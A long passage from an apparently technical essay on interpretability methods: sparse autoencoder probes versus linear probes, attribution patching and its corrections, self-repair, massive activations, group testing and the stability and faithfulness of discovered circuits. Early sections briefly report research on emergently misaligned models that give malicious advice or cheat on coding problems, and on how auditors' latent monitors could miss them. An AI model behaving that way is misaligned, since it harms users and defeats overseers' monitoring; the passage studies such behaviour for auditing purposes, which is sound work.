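*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents whose activation rises most in each domain and the 200 whose activation falls most, then chooses among them by hand, favouring descriptions that mention things like jailbreaks, toxic content or refusal. Choosing by description before steering saves steering runs, but it could miss a harmful latent whose description sounds innocent. One of OpenAI's final ten latents had the description "first person narrative", which few people would have picked out as a cause of malicious advice.

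### Comparisons with ordinary probes

The OpenAI study did not measure how much better its latents were than a simpler method, but Kantamneni and colleagues made that kind of comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes use the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the two classes. They tested these probes against five standard methods that read the model's activations directly, including logistic regression.

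SAE probes could win on some tasks by luck, so the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers also expected SAEs to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced between the classes or mislabelled, but found no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

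Much of one apparent success disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, while those that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text won on 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results "tricked" them until they found a stronger baseline.

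The latents did reveal flaws in the datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fires on punctuation predicted AI authorship well because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers later found the same flaw with logistic regression. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. Partly for this reason, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

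These results are strong evidence against using SAEs when labelled examples are available. A probe can use the labels to learn a direction from the whole activation, while an SAE probe is limited to latents learned without those labels, and the SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information. But the reviewer in SHIFT had no gender labels, and the OpenAI team had no prior list of personas. If SAEs have an advantage, it is more likely to be in finding things that nobody has labelled, which is harder to score.

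Losing to a probe is also weak evidence that an SAE's latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true units might give a probe only a slight advantage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests more directly whether SAEs have found anything real, by comparing them with random baselines.

### When a useful latent meets a new task

A latent that is useful for one purpose may be useless for another. The "primary" latent can detect a word but cannot steer the model, while the "hair" latent can steer it even though no one would find that latent by looking at its activations. Even a change of language can make a latent less useful. In the 113-task study, one latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences.

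In the audit, the toxic persona latent worked across several kinds of bad training data and also responded to the model that cheated on coding problems. But steering with it produced more illegal recommendations and no increase in factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could increase factual errors. An auditor who monitored only the toxic persona latent might therefore miss a model that had started giving false answers.

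This is manageable when people can retest a task whenever conditions change. A company that uses SHIFT can keep measuring its classifier on balanced data and stop using the method if accuracy falls. An auditor looking for unknown misbehaviour has no such score. They have to trust a latent in situations where nobody has measured its usefulness, so they need another reason to expect it to still work, such as evidence that its label is right or that the model relies on it.

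## Does a cheap first screen keep the units that matter?

An auditor who relies on a short list of latents also relies on the screen that produced it. A later causal test can remove irrelevant units from the list, but it can't restore relevant ones that the screen dropped. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about attribution patching, where patching a false positive exposes it but finding every false negative would require patching everything. The relevant measure is therefore recall, the share of all the important units that end up on the list.

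### Active latents and influential latents

The simplest screen keeps the latents with the highest average activation, as Enkhbayar did before applying knockoffs. Average activation is how often a latent fires times its average strength when it fires. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens at strength 20 averages 0.02, while one that fires on half of all tokens at strength 0.1 averages 0.05. A cut-off of 0.03 drops the first latent, even if the model depends on it whenever it fires.

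Among latents that do fire, activation strength is also a poor guide to influence. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the latents of one SAE in two ways, using reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly. One ranking used each latent's average activation over the prompt. The other multiplied the activation by the gradient of the answer's score, which amounts to attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They then set the top latents in each ranking to zero and counted the answers that still matched exactly.

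| Latents set to zero | Chosen by activation | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

The model still gave most of its answers without the ten most active latents, so a list of those ten would have left out much of what the answers depended on. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient ranking, because that ranking uses the same answer that the test then scores. It also provides little evidence about contrast scores, which subtract the activity shared by texts with and without the concept.

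### Two blind spots of the gradient

Gradient scores can miss important units. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching, which uses gradients, with exact patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common ways this happens.

The first involves attention. An attention head compares the query vector at the current position with the key vector at each available position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one position already has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero because a small change in that position's score has almost no effect, but a large change can still move the weight to other positions.

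If only one key changes, the attention weight on it is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the others. Suppose s is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is 0.000335, so the gradient gives a linear estimate of −10 × 0.000335, or about −0.0034, which is too small by a factor of more than 250.

The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights w′ that the patched query or key would produce, and uses the gradient only from there on:

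(w′ − w) · ∂L/∂w

For all the queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward runs.

The second problem is cancellation. A unit can affect the output directly and also indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by just 10% makes it −0.99, and the estimated total drops to 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate for each of the model's L layers with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values:

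score = (1/(L − 1)) Σ |estimate without layer ℓ|, summed over ℓ = 1 to L

In a 12-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the unit's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10. It matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, but the unit no longer looks negligible. The repair requires L extra backward passes.

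This repair corrected several missed neurons on one prompt. Two of the three most serious misses were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss must have another explanation.

On the tested prompts, AtP* missed only a small minority of the important units. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so it matters less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* only for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they suggest using its attention repair for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

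### A sampling check for missed units

AtP* has no guarantee against further misses, so Kramár and colleagues also check the units outside the top of the ranking. They patch random subsets of these units, including each unit with probability p, and estimate the effect of unit n as

Î(n) = (average effect of subsets with n) − (average effect of subsets without n)

Each run gives information about every remaining unit at once. The statistical test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that a unit's effect is at least θ, then checks whether the data rule this out. The smallest θ ruled out for every remaining unit is an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen level of confidence. In one experiment, the check found the unit with the largest effect outside the top 1,024 fairly early. In another, where the screen had missed no large effects, the limit kept falling as the researchers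 added samples.

The estimate assumes that the effects of units roughly add up, but the effects of redundant units don't. If either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, patching a subset of units breaks the behaviour only when the subset contains both heads. The estimated effect of the first head is therefore p, the chance that the subset also contains the second, whereas patching the first head alone would have no effect. The paper that introduced the method treats such interactions as a small bias, but here that bias is the only evidence that the head matters.

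### Corrections since AtP*

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network after the patched unit, which a repair to one step cannot capture. They add a second-order term. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the corrected estimate is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

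The ratio R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ| compares the second-order term that attribution patching leaves out with its first-order estimate. When R is near 1, the two are about the same size, so the estimate may be unreliable.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, one attention head in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching ranks it 27th, so a list of the top 20 heads would omit it. Its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

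In the saturated attention example, the second-order term is about −0.017, so R is 5 and the unit gets flagged. But the corrected estimate is only −0.020, while the true change is −0.88, because the curve is almost flat at s = 8. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.95, which is much closer.

Zhang and Wang also found that several steps were needed when they ran Pythia-410M on IOI. For the five most important components, the average error was 22% with attribution patching, 47% with one correction and 18% with five steps. The warning is also imprecise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of R = 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large.

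A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses some of the exact tests on units with low scores. The method divides the units into equal groups by estimated effect and patches a few from each. It uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured unit, and uses the remaining tests on the units with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same compute only on the largest estimates.

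Adding the same number to every unmeasured unit can't single out an important one. A second version is more likely to find it, because it first tests the components that tended to have large errors on earlier prompts. But Zhang and colleagues took those earlier measurements on heads with large estimates, so they might never measure the errors of a head whose estimates are always low.

### Units with a backup

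Exact patching underrates a unit that has a backup, so a screen that reproduced exact patching perfectly would underrate it too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate how much the layer's output directly raised the logit of the most likely next token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

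For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, the random removal of parts during training, so dropout can't explain why later layers compensated.

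*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for single attention heads in models of several sizes and families. It measures each head only on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect is largest, to avoid counting noise as repair. Many heads in later layers had partial backups, and the repair was imperfect.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. A pipeline that requires an ablation effect of at least 1.0 would reject this head. A screen that also accepted units with a large direct effect would keep it, and computing the direct effect for every unit takes little time. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, the direct effect is zero for any unit that affects the output only through later units, so the screen still needs ablation.

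### Massive activations in the top 50

A ranking by exact ablation can also fail when artefacts fill a fixed-length list and leave no room for other units. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and several Pythia models. Early layers of these models write very large values into a few dimensions at certain tokens, so the first principal component (PC1) holds most of the variance in the middle-layer activations, up to 99.9%.

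A TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 from several latents that each point only partly along it. For example, in two dimensions, let PC1 be (1, 0) and let two latents have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). When both have strength 100, their second components cancel and the sum is (120, 0). Removing the second latent leaves (60, 80), which puts a large value into a dimension that should hold zero. The model's performance then drops sharply, so the latent looks very important, although another training run could split PC1 differently.

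In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Delisle and Tan also removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested it on, which supports the explanation that ablation breaks a cancellation.

Their simplest remedy is to leave out of the ranking any latent j for which

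cos²(dⱼ, v₁) ≥ 0.01

where dⱼ is the latent's direction and v₁ is PC1. This excludes between 0.72% and 3.92% of the latents in use. Of the 50 highest-ranked latents that remain, 77.5–96% recur across seeds, depending on the model. In GPT-2, the mean ablation effect of the top 50, measured as the rise in next-token prediction loss, falls from 0.0966 to 0.0130.

The exclusion rule removes 87% of the average effect, so the new list is much worse by effect size alone. But its latents were more useful in a test where Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Latents from the original lists never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, while those from the new lists succeeded in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant and the top latents already recurred in most runs, the success rate stayed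 at 64–65%.

The exclusion rule can drop good units. Five of the ten dictionaries contained one or two latents that pointed almost straight along PC1 and recurred in every run, and the rule removes them. How well the rule works also depends on how the SAE was trained. Adding a penalty on activation strength in GPT-2 raised the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 from 65 to 1,307, but 72% of them now recurred. Researchers should therefore check whether aligned latents recur before excluding them.

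### Testing units in groups

Group testing can search a large set of candidates without relying on a score for each unit. The researcher ablates many units together. If little changes, the whole group is dropped from the search, and otherwise the researcher splits it in two and tests each half. Finding one important unit among 1,024 takes ten rounds of splitting, or about 20 tests. For k important units among N, the number of tests is of the order of

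k log(N/k) + k

Finding 40 important units among 43,008 would take about 440 tests (40 × 10.1 + 40, using base-2 logarithms) instead of 43,008. The true number may be a few times larger, since the formula gives only the order of magnitude.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) describe the method in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. One of their tasks uses arithmetic prompts of the form "a + b =" with numbers up to 299. They take the prompts that a model answers correctly, replace some coordinates of an MLP's output with their averages, and count the answers that become wrong. A coordinate is important if replacing it alone changes at least 20% of the answers in either of two sets of prompts. Because each test uses a limited sample, they keep searching a group of coordinates as long as the upper confidence limit on its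 share of changed answers is at least 20%.

In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, replacing a group of 475 coordinates left at most 1% of answers correct, and so did replacing one half of the group (238 coordinates). Searching that half led to a single coordinate whose replacement left at most 3% correct. Replacing the other half left more than 80% correct, but that was enough damage to continue the search, which found two coordinates with weaker effects.

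The formula applies only if two conditions hold. A group that contains an important unit must have a large effect, or the search will discard it, and a group without one must have a small effect, or the search will waste tests on it. Units that cancel each other violate the first condition. The second fails when units are redundant, since a pair may have a large effect together although neither unit does alone, and when the search splits the pair, it finds no large effect in either half.

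To measure recall, the researchers also tested every candidate coordinate one at a time for some combinations of model and task. The totals below cover arithmetic and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests).

| Answers changed by the coordinate alone | Found by group testing | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100% | 129 of 133 | 97.0% |
| 30–50% | 215 of 274 | 78.5% |
| 20–30% | 447 of 791 | 56.5% |
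| All | 791 of 1,198 | 66.0% |

The recall of 97.0%, with 2.14% of the computation needed to test everything, applies only to the strongest coordinates. Recall also depended on the direction of the change. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, group testing found 120 of the 160 coordinates whose removal broke correct answers, but only 11 of the 168 whose removal corrected wrong ones. This difference is consistent with the first condition. Removing a group may take out both a coordinate that causes an error and others that the right answer needs, so the answer stays wrong.

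These recall figures also leave out anything lost before the group tests, because Sovrano and colleagues used EAP-IG to choose the candidates. They kept a long list. In Qwen2-7B, keeping only the 50 coordinates with the highest EAP-IG scores would have removed most of those with the largest ablation effects. Of the 50 with the highest scores, 37 were in layer 27 and none were in layers 3 or 4, but 42 of the 50 with the largest effects found by the group search were in layers 3 and 4. The two methods use different replacement values, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

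Most of the selected coordinates seem unlikely to be essential to everything the model does. In Qwen2-7B, only nine of the 135 coordinates found for arithmetic were also among the 120 found for jailbreaking. The comparison matters because a coordinate that ruins nearly every sum might be essential to everything, as massive activations can be.

### A test of the discarded units

The group-testing argument for screening is strong when a few units have large effects, but weak when many moderate effects matter. Researchers can check which case applies by running the final causal test on a random sample of the discarded units. In the earlier example, a screen cut 16,384 latents to 300. Testing 300 of the 16,084 discarded latents would take another 100 minutes, the same time as testing the shortlist.

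Suppose 100 latents on the shortlist pass the causal test, as do 3 in the sample of discarded latents, a pass rate of 1% for the sample. That rate implies that the screen missed about 161 latents, so its estimated recall is 100/261, or 38%. Even if none in the sample had passed, the 95% upper limit on the pass rate would be about 1%, which still allows for about 160 missed latents. A pipeline's results should therefore include the estimated recall and its uncertainty alongside the number of latents that passed.

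The sample should include units from every part of the ranking, because misses may cluster just below the cut-off. Researchers should weight the results by the size of each part and, as in the group-testing results, report recall separately for different effect sizes. A random sample will probably miss a single very important unit, so researchers also need an upper bound on the largest missed effect, which they can estimate from random subsets as in AtP*. Neither the sample nor the bound reliably finds units that back each other up. To find those, researchers can list every group that had a large effect even though none of its units did alone, then test the units in each group in pairs.

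## Do discovered circuits survive new data and other settings?

Even a screen that misses nothing on one set of prompts may choose different units on another. Circuits are especially prone to this because most of the faster discovery methods score each edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the edges above a cut-off. A small change in an average can therefore add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

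Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how large these changes are. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on individual prompts from IOI and the later-year task. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effect with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

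Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but perhaps not enough to rank edges near the cut-off reliably. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.52. If the standard deviation is half the mean, a random sample of 100 prompts ranks them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. If it is one and a half times the mean, the error rate is about 43% with 100 prompts and 3% with 10,000. An edge with ten times the effect of its rivals would almost never be ranked below them.

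### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues then ran the whole discovery process repeatedly with EAP-IG. They used IOI, the later-year task and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They ran these tasks on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version.

Their main test is the bootstrap. They made a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others were missing. They did this 100 times, found a circuit each time, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also ran one test with newly generated datasets and another with paraphrased prompts.

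The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges when the index is 0.561, and 89% when it is 0.8. The table also gives the circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new data | Jaccard, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
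|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Later year | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
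| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The three averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple. For the five combinations that went through all three tests, the averages are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2 small's perfect scores on agreement also inflate the first two published averages, because its circuit for that task has only one edge.

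The bootstrap gives much less overlap than new data, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so the two tests should produce similar variation. On IOI, however, Llama's circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and only 15% in the new-data test. The tests therefore probably differed in something else, such as the size or source of the datasets, and the 0.561 may not measure resampling alone.

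Many of the Llama circuits also reproduce the model's behavior poorly, so their instability is weak evidence that working circuits are unstable. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are a better test because they disagree with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their overlap was 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one with the single-edge circuit passes. They caution that instability doesn't prove a circuit is unidentifiable. Some of the variation may come from small samples or rough estimates, and more data and better methods could reduce it.

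### Two circuits with three edges in common

Settings can change a circuit even more than data can. On the later-year task in Llama Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19. Another version found 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The Jaccard index for the two circuits was 0.086, which means that they share 3 edges out of 35 in total:

3 / (10 + 28 − 3) = 3/35 ≈ 0.086

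This is partly due to the difference in size. Even if all 10 edges had been among the 28, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.357.

The 28-edge version adds up each edge's scores and replaces activations with averages, while the 10-edge version takes the median score and uses values from a corrupted prompt. A third circuit, which adds up the scores but uses corrupted values, separates the effects of these two changes. It has 16 edges and an index of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit. Since 16/28 is 0.571, all 16 edges must be among the 28. Changing the replacement value therefore only removed edges. Switching to the median then replaced most of the 16 that remained.

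All five circuits that used corrupted values had an error of 0.20 and the same KL divergence to two digits, although they ranged from 10 to 23 edges and some overlapped very little. Similarly, on IOI, five circuits of 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. Perhaps circuits this small barely affect the output, and the score mostly reflects the patched remainder of the model. The matching scores therefore don't establish that two almost unrelated circuits do the job equally well.

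Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the choice was far from random. But just 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%.

### Weighting each slope by the change in activation

Some of this noise comes from the way EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect. It multiplies the average slope along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one by the total change in the activation. This gives every step on the path the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiplied each slope by the change that occurs in its own step:

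conductance = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here gₖ is the slope and aₖ the activation at step k. In an example adapted from their proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which equals the conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. If a second activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, both methods give its true effect of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although patching the second would change the output more.

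Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks also combine branches in nonlinear ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for them.

To test stability, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 for each task. They used the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, with two GPT-2 and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found circuits for one sentence pattern at a time. Conductance gave higher overlap between the subsets' circuits than EAP-IG did, or at least equal overlap, for about the same amount of computation, and its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. At least part of the variation under resampling is therefore estimation error that a better score can remove. These experiments did not include the Llama models,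 where Méloux and colleagues found the least overlap.

### Swapping circuits between common and rare words

Even when two circuits differ, they may perform the same function. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. In a sequence of unrelated words, the model reads six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

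They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a mixed control condition. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new words each time, producing 75 circuits. In the table, accuracy is the share of sequences for which the circuit predicts the right word.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
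|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

These circuits work well, at least in the four larger models, but they are unstable. Most of the disagreement between them isn't due to word frequency, since repeated runs on the same frequency band also disagree. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs. Yet a circuit tested on the words from another run was 99–102% as accurate as it was on its own words.

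Redundancy would explain this, since ACDC keeps only one of two heads when either would suffice. It would also explain why the edges shared by all five conditions are not enough. If some circuits keep the first head and others keep the second, the intersection contains neither. In Pythia-1.4B, the intersection reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M. A researcher can therefore get a more stable circuit by keeping the edges that most runs select. Certified Circuits takes a similar approach with a much stricter vote.

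Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The evidence is less direct than it sounds, because the measured gains equal the entire gap between the intersection and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include many that several conditions share. The accuracy columns in the table allow essentially the same comparison without that complication.

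The averages don't show that circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The rare-word circuits are somewhat larger, and the researchers think they contain most of the edges that common words need. If so, the common-word circuits are incomplete versions of the same mechanism, but relying on one would still lead to wrong answers about rare words.

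As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, though subtler differences would be harder to find.

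Another test is less informative. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from a sequence in another band, and the output changed to match the replacement in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models. But in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M they did this in the last layer, where the activation should already contain the answer. The swap would probably work there even if the model computed its answers differently in the two bands.

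On subject-verb agreement, circuits again did almost as well on other bands as on their own, with accuracy differing by 0.002 to 0.019. Here the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models.

### New sentence patterns

Every copying prompt in that study has the same form. Wu and colleagues varied the form and found much larger differences. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, with patterns such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, and they overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the pattern in IOI and in Pythia-160M.

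This does not necessarily contradict the high overlap under paraphrase in the study by Méloux and colleagues, which left out agreement. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which blends the edges that different prompts need.

Low overlap alone doesn't show that the circuits work differently, as the copying task demonstrates. For one pair of prompts, the researchers also swapped the circuits. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the one for "The teachers the parent" had 754, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. For the teachers prompt, this was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the senators circuit it was −0.22, meaning the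 wrong verb forms were more probable. The reverse swap had a smaller effect, lowering the score for the senators prompt from 0.35 in the full model to 0.26.

This single pair of prompts shows that a circuit can have the opposite effect on a new sentence pattern, but not how often such failures occur. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. That is possible, but a few circuits could also cover most patterns, as the two groups for agreement suggest.

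They also checked whether sparse models, trained so that most weights are zero, would use a single circuit for every pattern, and found that these models did not. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the overlap between circuits for different patterns was 0.31 in one sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. This overlap increased as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks.

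### Scores that depend on the ablation

To find out whether two circuits do the same work, a researcher has to score them, and the score depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes or edges;
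- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or a value from another prompt;
- whether to replace it at every token position or only some;
- whether to ablate a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to apply this to the circuit or to everything else.

Each earlier study in the comparison differed from all the others in at least one of these choices. Faithfulness scores of 90% in one paper and 80% in another therefore don't show which circuit is better.

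In the copying experiments, measured accuracy depended heavily on which edges the test kept intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B. Accuracy was 0.12 when they kept only those edges, and about 0.97 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component that contributed at least one selected edge. The more permissive test makes an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect because it restores many connections that ACDC had removed.

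The results also depend on what replaces the ablated edges' values. Adding the rest of a circuit's edges to the shared ones raised accuracy by 0.756 when the ablated edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, by 0.141 when they carried averages, and by 0.004 when they carried zeros. With corrupted values, the gain on other conditions was 97% of the gain on the circuit's own condition, but with averages it was only 66%. This shortfall with averages was not statistically significant, but the evidence that the circuits are interchangeable is still strongest with corrupted values, the ablation the researchers used to find them.

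Faithfulness scores can also vary widely from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues trace much of this variation to division by a small number. As on the MIB benchmark, faithfulness is how far the circuit moves a measure such as the logit difference, divided by how far the full model moves it. Unfaithfulness, U, is how far this ratio is from 1. If the full model moves the measure by 0.30 and the circuit moves it by 0.25, U is 0.17. If the full model moves it by 0.005 and the circuit by 0.055, U is 10, although the gap is still 0.05. In the experiments, U reached 20 on one agreement prompt, while most prompts with the same pattern had low values. The highest values usually came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour hardly changed, so the researchers consider this variation largely harmless.

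They recommend adding up the movements over all prompts before dividing. This prevents one prompt with a tiny Q from dominating the result, but it allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. In the example, the model and the circuit both total 0.305, so the combined unfaithfulness is zero even though the circuit is off by 0.05 on each prompt. Reporting the average absolute gap as well would reveal these errors.

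Given these problems, the most useful way to compare two circuits is to run each one on the other's prompts, keeping only its selected edges intact and using the same replacement values for both. By this standard, most of the variation between repeated runs in the copying task affects only which interchangeable edges appear in the diagram. The loss on rare words and the reversal on a new sentence pattern affect what the circuit does, so anyone who plans to edit or monitor a model has to allow for them. It is still unclear whether the later-year circuits of 10 and 28 edges behave differently, because their equal error means little until someone shows that circuits this small reproduce any of the model's behavior.

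## Does passing the tests show that a feature's label is right?

A latent can recur across training runs, predict a concept on new text and change what the model writes, and still have the wrong label. Suppose a latent fires on the word "wait", and models write "wait" in most texts where they reason step by step. The label "reasoning" would then fit nearly every example, including new ones. Its predictions would differ from those of the correct label, "the word 'wait'", only on less common texts, such as a proof that never uses the word or a notice asking patients to wait for the nurse. A researcher who doesn't look for such texts can easily keep the wrong label.

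### A dead salmon and a random network

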